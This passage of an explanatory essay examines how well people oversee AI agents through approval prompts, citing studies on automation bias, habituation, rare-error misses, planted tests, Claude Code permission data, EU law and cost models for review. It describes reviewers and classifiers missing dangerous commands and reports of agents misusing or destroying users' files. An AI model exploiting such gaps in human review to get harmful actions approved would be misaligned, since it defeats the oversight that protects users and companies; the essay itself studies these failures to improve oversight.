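The researchers then linked the checklist to the full trace and compared the new screen with the original. Each participant judged finished tasks on both screens, and half of the agent's answers were wrong. When people caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new screen, against 271 with the old. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 35 to 37 correct judgments out of 48 (72.9% to 77.1%). The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each screen, so the small gain came entirely from accepting more correct answers. When people missed an error, their average confidence was higher with the new screen, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale against 3.6 with the old.

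With only 12 participants, these estimates are rough. The interval for the increase in false confidence barely excludes zero, and the interval for the time saved includes zero. The checklist's design is a plausible cause of the false confidence. The researchers filled it in from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the reviewer saw a green tick. Hossain and colleagues avoided this by taking the ledger's facts from recorded events and leaving the verdict to the reviewer. Their volunteers' confidence matched their accuracy somewhat better with the ledger than with the log. But a ledger containing a wrong statement might mislead people in the same way, and they haven't yet tested that.

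An agent's path also affects what people don't look at. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied people overseeing an agent on manipulative websites. Dark patterns are designs that push visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing. The study used 16 tasks, each built around a different dark pattern. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing the other eight. They could pause the recording, let it continue to signal approval, or skip the task to signal disagreement.

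People overseeing the agent fell for fewer manipulations than people working alone. Tang and colleagues say avoidance improved in 14 of the 16 tasks, but in their own figures it rose in ten, stayed the same in four and fell in two. Avoidance of harmful default settings rose from 33% to 80%, and avoidance of trick questions from 45% to 82%. Avoidance of forced registration, where a site demands an account for no good reason, fell from 40% to 25%. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so any single figure could easily change if the study were repeated.

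Not all of the improvement came from people noticing the manipulations. Participants often stopped the task because the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and so avoided manipulations they had never noticed. Every task contained a dark pattern, so stopping was never a mistake, and the study can't show how often the same people would have stopped harmless tasks. Some of the improvement may also be due to Operator, which the researchers chose because it had avoided the most manipulations in an earlier test without people.

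Participants were slightly less aware of dark patterns when they watched the agent, reporting that they noticed none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling, meaning that people looked at the product the agent had selected or the tab it had opened and ignored the rest. One participant said that after the agent clicked on an item, they "did not even see other ones". Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent had made its choices. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missing something as they did so.

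An approval request narrows the reviewer's attention even more than a recording does, because the agent has already chosen the action. If the invoice agent asks to pay the packaging supplier, the finance manager will think about that payment and is unlikely to think about the duplicate invoice from another supplier that the agent paid last week under an allow rule.

### Making the reviewer decide first

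If people approve too readily, the screen could require them to do more before approving. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) collect several such measures in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. A reviewer might record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" For consequential actions, a second person might also review the request. Theirs is a position paper and tests none of these measures. They warn that people may dislike systems that curb overreliance, citing earlier experiments on "cognitive forcing", meaning designs that require someone to think before accepting a machine's answer.

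*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered, randomized test of having people decide before they see an AI's recommendation. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. Half saw the AI's recommendation before they listened. The other half listened and committed to an answer, then saw the recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. They then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

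Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation did not help. Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The initial answers of participants who decided first did not get significantly worse as the AI deteriorated, so they were giving up correct answers after seeing wrong recommendations. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, their final answers were 52% correct, compared with 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The pattern across all four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but the gap in the last block, taken alone, could be due to chance. An interval calculated from the published averages and spreads runs from about 2 points in favour of deciding first to 27 points against it.

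Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 18 reported a decline when asked directly about changes. Participants lost confidence in their own judgment sooner than they lost trust in the AI, perhaps because of the 96% figure. If so, the exercise helped people form an opinion but gave them no grounds for defending it when the AI disagreed.

That may limit how far the result applies to approval requests. A physician wearing headphones can consult only the same recording, but the finance manager can call the packaging supplier on a phone number she already has and write down the account number before she opens the invoice. If the invoice shows a different account number, she doesn't need much confidence in her own judgment to refuse. A company should make her do this only when the fact she is checking isn't in its own systems. If the supplier's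 account number is already in the accounts database, the software can compare the numbers for her every time.

### Reasons, delays and a second approver

Requiring a written reason is easy and gives auditors something to read, but it may not change decisions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to explain every verdict in writing, yet with the flowchart, they still accepted or failed to reject 61% of the wrong answers. The study had no comparison group that gave verdicts without explanations, so it can't show whether, or how much, writing them helped. It does show that people can fill in the box with little effort. A reason such as "The process looks reasonable" can be sincere and still apply to nearly any request.

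A narrower question would be harder to answer without checking. The finance manager can answer "Why do you approve this payment?" by typing "valid invoice", but can't honestly answer "Who confirmed the new account, and on what phone number?" until somebody has made the call. However, the designer has to know in advance which fact matters, and for a request like the one about report.csv, that fact comes from several steps earlier.

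An enforced delay keeps the approve button inactive for some seconds or minutes, on the theory that people decide badly because they decide fast. The programming study offers some support for this. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks without typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking. But the extra minutes may be a result of success as much as a cause, since people who find a defect then have to repair it and test the repair.

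The four-screen experiment gives a reason to doubt that making reviewers wait helps. People using the log took longer than people using the ledger and, if anything, approved more malicious requests. Nor would a delay help a reviewer catch a cumulative violation on a conventional prompt, because the prompt doesn't show the evidence. After thirty seconds, she would still know only the recipient and the file name. A delay could still be useful if she spends the time consulting something else, or if it gives a colleague a chance to object. For either purpose an hour would be better than thirty seconds, but the company would have to accept that urgent payments wait too.

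In theory, requiring a second approver looks like the strongest of these measures. Volunteers with the ledger approved 24.2% of malicious requests. If two such reviewers both had to approve a request, and their mistakes were unrelated, only about 6% of malicious requests would get through. But if each reviewer approved 85.8% of good requests, together they would approve only about 74%, and the company would hold up about a quarter of its legitimate work.

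The 6% is almost certainly too optimistic, because people tend to miss the same things. In the programming study, participants fixed the silent defect in 75% of attempts at the easiest task and 8% of attempts at the hardest. Two people working separately would both have missed the defect about 6% of the time on the easiest task and about 85% of the time on the hardest. A second reviewer therefore helps most where one reviewer already does fairly well, and very little on cases that are hard for everybody. Violations that span several steps are probably among the hard cases.

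The second approver may also rely on the first. If the screen shows that the finance manager has already approved the payment, her approval becomes one more recommendation, and the physicians' results give little reason to think that people easily resist recommendations. She may also read less carefully because she knows a colleague will check the request after her. Hiding each person's decision from the other until both have answered would remove some of this reliance, but every request would then need two full reviews.

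Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the reviewer should not be someone who benefits from the approval. A purchasing manager who needs packaging delivered on Monday has a reason to approve the payment too readily that somebody in accounts doesn't have. A second approver with different information is likely to help at least as much as one with different interests. Two people who read the same invoice will see the same plausible account number, but an approver who rings the supplier can find out that it is wrong.

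## How repeated requests change the reviewer's judgment

A finance manager who approves payments every Friday may phone the packaging supplier to check its new bank account in the first month, but not in the tenth. She may have stopped noticing requests that always look the same (habituation). She may have come to trust an agent that is nearly always right (automation bias). Or she may overlook a bad payment because bad payments are rare. All three can happen at once in an office, but researchers have studied them separately, and a company has to counter each one differently.

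### Habituation to a repeated prompt

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments. In the first, people viewed computer security warnings every day for a five-day working week while the researchers recorded their brain activity and eye movements. Attention to the warnings declined over the week but recovered at least partly from one day to the next. In the second, people installed apps on their own phones over three weeks and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. They heeded the warnings less and less. Compliance fell much more slowly among people whose warnings kept changing in appearance, and was still high after three weeks.

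If people had concluded that the permissions were harmless, a new appearance shouldn't have made much difference, so at least part of the decline came from seeing the same thing again. The overnight recovery suggests that people habituate less to a weekly request than to fifty requests in an afternoon. For the Friday payments, habituation is probably a bigger worry by the twelfth invoice of a morning than by the fortieth week.

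Repetition can also weaken a response for a good reason. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed how 112 primary care clinicians responded to computer alerts from 2010 to 2013. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder in an appointment. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. But their acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, as it would have if they were simply getting used to them. The number of patients they saw made no difference to acceptance.

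A doctor is probably right to dismiss a third reminder about a vaccine that the patient has already refused twice. The study was observational and can't show how many dismissals were like that, but it suggests that a company should look first at requests that tell the reviewer nothing new. If the agent asks the finance manager to approve the same €60 phone bill every month, a different colour on the screen might regain her attention, but her attention would be of little use for that request.

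### Trust in an agent that is usually right

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

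The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the system's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. Some of the difference arises because correct suggestions help. But even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The rarity of wrong suggestions can't explain this, because nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong.

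Training people to question AI doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) report a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. The physicians diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Those who received correct advice throughout scored about 85%, and those who received deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73%. The heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues (2026) had a similar result, with people giving up correct answers after seeing wrong recommendations.

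*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that failed to report certain events. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of those events, while students without it responded correctly to 97%. An invoice agent that marks suspicious invoices could have the same effect. If it marks one of the twelve, the manager will look hard at that one and may check the other eleven less carefully than she would have without any marks.

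### Bad requests that hardly ever come

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 test cases into the normal workload of a hospital's breast cancer screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Half of the cases showed cancer, and radiologists missed 30% of those. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half of the images showed cancer, and missed 12%. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because the second reading was a test rather than daily work. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found a similar effect in the laboratory. People looking for tools in simulated luggage missed 7% of them when half the bags contained one and 30% when one bag in a hundred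 did.

After later experiments, Wolfe's group attributed most of this to people wanting more evidence before they report a target when targets are rare. That is partly sensible. If half of all slightly odd invoices were fraudulent, the finance manager should phone about every one, but if only one in five hundred were, she would spend most of her time on the phone to honest suppliers. But a missed fraud costs the same however rare fraud becomes.

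Requests that deserve refusal are probably rare for most agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public interface. A model classified 0.8% of them as irreversible, including actions such as emailing a customer, and most of those were presumably fine. Reviewers at work would therefore probably miss a larger share of bad requests than the volunteers who tested the four approval screens, since half of the requests the volunteers saw were malicious.

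### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which human testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Habituation, trust and rarity could all have contributed to this low rate. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous.

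Testers refused the planted command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

This looks like habituation, but other explanations also fit. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester has seen the agent behave well about fifty times, which builds trust and makes danger seem rarer. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the planted prompt at random. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they may have cared less than someone working on a real project. A follow-up study could separate these explanations by independently varying the look of the prompts, the agent's record of mistakes and the number of planted commands.

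Even fresh testers approved five out of six dangerous commands, which is at least as worrying as the decline. Fatigue can't explain much of that starting figure. Some testers may not have understood the command, and others may not have seen the prompt as a question they needed to answer.

The experiment also suggests how much a tired person adds to an automatic check. Anthropic's classifier missed 116 of the planted commands, and the testers refused six of those. A company that relies on a person to catch what a classifier misses shouldn't count on much more than that unless it also changes what the person sees or how often they have to look.

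Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default, so an independent replication would be valuable. We can also infer little from the testers' low score about the finance manager, who answers a dozen requests a week about money she is responsible for.

### What Claude Code users do as they gain experience

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. It took the newer figure as a sign that many people click by reflex, but acknowledged that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

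The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work, which suggests that they don't approve whatever an agent puts in front of them. A plan comes once per task, is written in ordinary language, and can be rejected as an easy way to ask for something different, whereas a permission prompt may come dozens of times and show a line of code. The comparison doesn't prove that users judge plans better, since plans may be wrong more often.

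According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The 97% therefore covers only the requests that users were still shown.

The February 2026 autonomy study found that, among people who had signed up since September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.

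Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of method, in which beginners approve each step while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* instead emphasizes that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The rate of intervention rose by four percentage points, which is consistent with both accounts.

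Whether interruptions can replace approvals depends on when and why they happen. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), while 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic doesn't report how many stopped a harmful action before it took effect. It notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also unusually keen users, so the trend may partly reflect differences between people rather than changes in individuals.

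In the real coding sessions collected in *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to the agent. Much more often, they let it finish and then told it what to correct. They interrupted or objected on about half of all prompts, so they were clearly paying attention to the results. But correcting the agent afterward would be too late to stop a bank transfer. The finance manager would have to interrupt within the second or two that the agent needs to send it.

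### What practitioners report

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring".

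People usually underreport their own carelessness, so the true shares are probably higher. The respondents were also volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and online forums, and may have had stronger opinions about permissions than most users.

The interviews suggest that reviewers' attention varies between requests more than it steadily declines. In the survey, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. Deadlines have the opposite effect. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something described reading nothing, testing the result and shipping it. If most people work like this, a decline in average attention hides a mix of very quick approvals and a few careful ones. A reviewer can then be sensible on average but still easy to fool with a harmful request that looks routine.

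The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 rarely watched an agent as it worked, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. Some noticed trouble only through indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. In the 2026 survey, however, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. The two findings are compatible if people step in when they happen to notice a problem but don't watch for problems.

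In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had let actions run without a prompt. In 31, the user saw a prompt that didn't show what the command would do, such as a request to run "python3 setup.py", which executes whatever code the file contains. Some reports fell into both groups.

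The reports are mostly about people who had turned off approval, and they contain much less about people who looked at a request and misjudged it. Zhong and colleagues blame the number of prompts, since without auto-approve people had to answer hundreds per session. That is plausible, but a public complaint seldom reveals why somebody changed a setting months earlier. The reports also don't show how risky auto-approve is compared with manual review, because people write about disasters and nobody knows how many sessions of either kind went well. In 40% of the cases where the outcome was known, the files could not be fully recovered.

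### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Reviewers who approve 93% of requests may still be checking them carefully. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. One reviewer refuses all 100, along with 600 harmless requests that looked odd to her. Another refuses 700 requests at random. Both approve 93% of requests, but the second reviewer stops only about 7 of the harmful ones on average.

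| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests approved | 9,300 (93%) | 9,300 (93%) |
| Harmful requests refused | 100 of 100 | About 7 of 100 |
| Harmless requests refused | 600 of 9,900 (6.1%) | About 693 of 9,900 (7.0%) |
| Share of refusals that were right | 1 in 7 | 1 in 100 |

The two reviewers have the same approval rate, but the careful one approves none of the harmful requests and the other approves 93% of them. They also refuse harmless requests at nearly the same rate. A rise in approvals can even be an improvement. If the careful reviewer learned to recognize the 600 harmless requests she now refuses, her approval rate would climb to 99% and she would still stop every harmful one.

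An approval rate is informative only when harmful requests outnumber refusals, because the reviewer must then have approved some harmful ones. If 10% of requests are harmful and the reviewer refuses 3% of all requests, she approves at least 70% of the harmful ones, even if every refusal is correct. Harmful requests are usually too rare for this conclusion to follow from the approval rate.

The two reviewers differ in how much more often they refuse harmful requests than harmless ones. The careful reviewer refuses harmful requests about 16 times as often as harmless ones, while the random reviewer refuses both equally often. A very rough version of this comparison is possible for Claude Code. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at about the same rate as ordinary users, they could tell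 the difference to some extent, though badly. Late in a session, their refusal rate was 5%, barely above 3%, so by then they may hardly have been distinguishing at all. Settling this would require the testers' refusal rate for harmless prompts, which Anthropic hasn't published.

Some software already treats a high approval rate as a preference for fewer interruptions. In a test of *Hedwig*, after a simulated user approved 19 of 20 changes, the system stopped holding low-risk plans for approval, though signs of serious risk, such as files that affect security, still triggered a request. Salerno and colleagues object to such inferences because repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Removing the gate would lose seven catches from the random reviewer and a hundred from the careful one, but the software cannot distinguish the two reviewers by their approval rates.

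### Planting requests that deserve refusal

A company can test whether reviewers notice problems by giving them proposals that contain a material error. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which proposes a way to assess agents used by banks and similar firms, recommends such tests, with software that blocks the test action if a reviewer approves it. It also recommends recording response times and refusals, as IMDA does, and how often reviewers edit a proposal. If approval turns out to be a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company claims in its policy.

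A company can quickly identify the random reviewer by planting requests that should be refused. After five of them, the careful reviewer will have refused all five, while the random one has only about a 30% chance of having refused any. Smaller differences take many more tests to detect. A manager who catches 18 out of 20 has a measured rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. To tell a reviewer who catches 90% from one who catches 80%, a company would need to test each of them roughly 200 times. Most companies could therefore measure a team's overall catch rate but couldn't run enough tests to rank its members.

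Review time is easier to record but harder to interpret, because a long delay may only mean that the reviewer took a break. Comparing the same person's times across requests is probably more useful. If the finance manager takes ten seconds over a familiar supplier and four minutes over a new account, she is at least noticing the difference. If she takes ten seconds over both, the company should plant a false account number to see whether she catches it.

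Airports have the longest experience with planted tests. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then gets a message that they caught or missed a test image. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, examined when the results are good enough to judge a particular screener. They recommended pooling results to get enough data, using a large image library that represents the real threats, and allowing for what makes some images harder, such as the object's angle and the clutter around it.

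The same conditions apply to approval requests. If every planted invoice has a misspelled supplier name, the manager will learn to look for misspelled names. Each planted request also has to contain an error she could discover from her screen or with a phone call. If she couldn't discover it, the test measures the company's software, and it would be unfair to blame her for the result.

Planted tests can also change the behaviour they measure. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues found that short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets later, when targets were rare and there was no feedback. If the finance manager normally sees two bad invoices a year, adding twelve planted ones would make bad invoices seven times as common. The tests would also show her when she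 had missed something, which she might otherwise never learn.

A good score in such tests doesn't show that the whole system works. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those attempts tested entire checkpoints, including searches of passengers, which projected images of bags can't test. Similarly, planted invoices wouldn't test payments that an allow rule lets through without review.

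### What European law asks of the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, decide not to use that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. Article 26 requires organizations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

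These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the start of the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The rules would normally cover an agent that sorts job applications but not one that pays supplier invoices.

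Requiring reviewers to be aware of the problem is a modest demand. The physicians in the 2025 trial had taken a course on evaluating AI output, and wrong advice still appears to have misled them. Article 14 also requires effective oversight, so a regulator could ask for evidence that reviewers catch errors. However, the article sets no detection rate and doesn't mention planted tests.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorized by law. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

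The EU's data protection authorities said in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) that a company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee click "approve". The human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. If somebody routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it, the decision still counts as solely automated. The EU's Court of Justice went further in the 2023 SCHUFA case and held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

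An employee who approves everything fails this test. The random reviewer is harder to fault with it, because she changed 700 of 10,000 results and so had plenty of influence. An authority could still object that she never considered the relevant facts, but it would need evidence beyond her approval rate to show that.

### Can the requirement make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that such policies can do harm. He surveyed 41 of them, compared them with research on how people work with algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight the policies expect. The policies then legitimize flawed systems, because an agency can answer every objection by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the people who chose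 and built the system.

Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review that case before the agency went ahead. Green doesn't propose letting the algorithms run without human oversight.

One reply is that catching errors isn't the only reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists other roles, such as slowing a process down, giving reasons to the people affected and treating them with respect. An applicant who can argue with a loan officer may be better off even if the officer detects no more errors than the software does. This is a fair point about loans but a weak one about most agent actions. Approving the phone bill doesn't affect anyone's dignity, so if the finance manager catches no errors, accountability is the only reason left to ask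 her. The paper also warns that a person can be put in the loop merely to absorb liability, which is close to Green's complaint.

Another response is to accept that individual reviewers are unreliable and design institutions to compensate. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, proposes borrowing the checks that democracies use on officials, including duties to give reasons, limited terms and collective decisions. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, likewise argue that agents require more than a person in the loop. They discuss auditing, monitoring and steering as separate kinds of work and make recommendations for both the builders of agents and the organizations that deploy them.

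Green's demand for evidence looks more practical now than it did in 2022, because approval software can easily send reviewers false requests and record their answers. If a company found that its reviewers refused only 5% of planted requests to pay false accounts, it could hardly keep citing their approval as a safeguard. It could instead check account numbers automatically, send the reviewers fewer requests or take the payment tool away from the agent. But a company that chooses its own test can choose an easy one, so the evidence would be more convincing if someone outside the company wrote the planted requests.

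## How many requests a reviewer can handle

A company that sends its reviewers fewer requests gives them more time for each, but they can't refuse the ones it doesn't send. To decide which requests to leave out, the company has to compare the harm a review is likely to prevent with the time it takes and its effect on the reviewer's attention to later requests.

### What one review is worth

A review saves money when the action is harmful and the reviewer refuses it. It loses money when she refuses a good action, and it takes her time either way. The expected value of reviewing one action is therefore:

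V = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·B − c

Here p is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the chance that the reviewer refuses a harmful request, and L is the loss her refusal prevents. The chance that she refuses a good request is f, the loss from that mistake is B, and the cost of the review itself is c.

Suppose two requests in a thousand are harmful, a wrongful refusal costs $10 in phone calls and delay, and a review costs $0.50. Suppose also that the reviewer performs like the volunteers who used the conventional prompt in the four-screen experiment by Hossain and colleagues, who refused 45% of malicious requests (d) and 8.3% of benign ones (f). If a harmful action would lose $20,000, the expected saving per request is 0.002 × 0.45 × $20,000, or $18. Wrongful refusals cost about $0.83 per request and the review costs $0.50, so V is about $16.67. If a harmful action would lose only $500, the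 expected saving is $0.45 and V is about −$0.88. Review breaks even when a harmful action would lose about $1,476.

This is only an illustration, because half of the requests in the experiment were malicious, and people miss a larger share when bad requests are rare. If d were 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught planted commands, the break-even loss would rise to about $4,900. If d were 5%, their rate late in a session, it would be about $13,300. People who refuse so few bad requests probably refuse fewer good ones too, which would lower both figures somewhat.

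A better approval screen raises d, but it also takes longer to read. Volunteers using the ledger refused about 76% of malicious requests and took roughly twice as long per decision. If c doubles accordingly, the break-even loss is about $1,600, slightly higher than with the conventional prompt. But for losses above about $1,800, the ledger is worth more per review, and at $20,000 it is worth about $28, compared with $17 for the conventional prompt. A company could reasonably use a short prompt for moderate risks and a detailed screen for large ones.

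### Which requests to send first

When a reviewer has time for only some of the requests, the amount at stake and the chance of harm both matter. With the same d, f, B and c as before, three payments might compare like this:

| Payment | Chance it is harmful | Loss if it is | Value of a review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large, to a known account | 0.2% | $20,000 | $16.67 |
| Small, to a new account | 5% | $500 | $9.96 |
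| Small, to a known account | 0.2% | $500 | −$0.88 |

If the finance manager can check only one payment, she should check the large one, even though the small payment to a new account is 25 times as likely to be harmful. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves the general rule for a limited number of reviews, which is to send the reviewer the cases with the largest expected saving and stop when the saving reaches zero, even if the reviewer has time left. Because the cases with the largest expected saving go first, each additional hour of review saves less than the one before.

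The same paper shows that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the automatic system on the cases she receives. Suppose an agent's actions are fine 99.8% of the time. Volunteers with the conventional prompt would be right about 92% of the time on its requests, so if accuracy were the test, the company should never ask them. But accuracy is a poor basis for deciding whether to keep a gate. In the $20,000 example, asking the volunteers is still worth $16.67 each time, because a missed fraud costs two thousand times as much as a wrongful refusal.

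The value formula leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule that can cover them, written for software that reads figures from documents. Review is worthwhile if q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the chance that a figure is correct before review and r is the chance that it is wrong afterwards. If 0.2% of amounts are wrong and the finance manager mistypes one amount in 300 while editing, r is larger than the original error rate, so no loss is large enough to justify the review. A company might avoid this by letting her reject a payment but not retype the amount.

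Errors can also build on each other, for example when an agent files an invoice under the wrong supplier and then uses that record to approve the next one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect to a cost model, in which the expected harm per unreviewed action rises with the share of actions left unreviewed. In the model, it is best to review about a fifth of actions if that harm starts at about a third of the cost of a review, and about 92% if it starts at four-fifths. Without the build-up of errors, it would be best to review none in either case. The model assumes that every review removes all the harm, which no experiment on approval requests supports.

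### What reviews cost in practice

The volunteers who used the conventional prompt took a median of 16.3 seconds per decision, so a cost of $0.50 per decision works out to about $110 an hour. That might be reasonable for a manager's time, but it doesn't cover the time she needs to return to her earlier work.

People can also decide much faster. Participants in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) spent 142 seconds on 18 everyday requests from a simulated assistant, or about eight seconds each.

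A few seconds per request add up when an agent asks hundreds of times per session, as in the reports Zhong and colleagues collected. At 16.3 seconds each, 300 requests take about 80 minutes. With the ledger, they take about two and three-quarter hours. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) defines a reviewer's load as the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs, and compares it with the time available. If the number of requests doubles every year, a manager who now spends a quarter of her available time on approvals will need all of it in two years.

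Reviewers' time may cost companies more than running the model. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) puts human oversight at 70–75% of the variable cost of running a customer service agent at a bank, and the model's processing at 20–25%. For bank customer onboarding, McKinsey expects experts to review 10–20% of runs. It doesn't explain how it got these figures, so they are best read as a consultancy's rough estimates.

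How much human review an agent needs depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference that would amount to 960 reviews on 10,000 pieces of work. Presumably the second system gave better signals about which of its answers were doubtful.

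### When each request makes the next review worse

So far, d has been the same for the third request of the day and the three-hundredth. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets worse as requests accumulate. Her reliability at review number l is:

r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02·max(0, l − C))

C is the number of requests a reviewer can handle before she starts to tire. Up to that point she catches every dangerous action. Each further request lowers her reliability by two percentage points until it reaches 20%, where it stays. With C = 25, her reliability is 50% at the 50th review and reaches 20% at the 65th.

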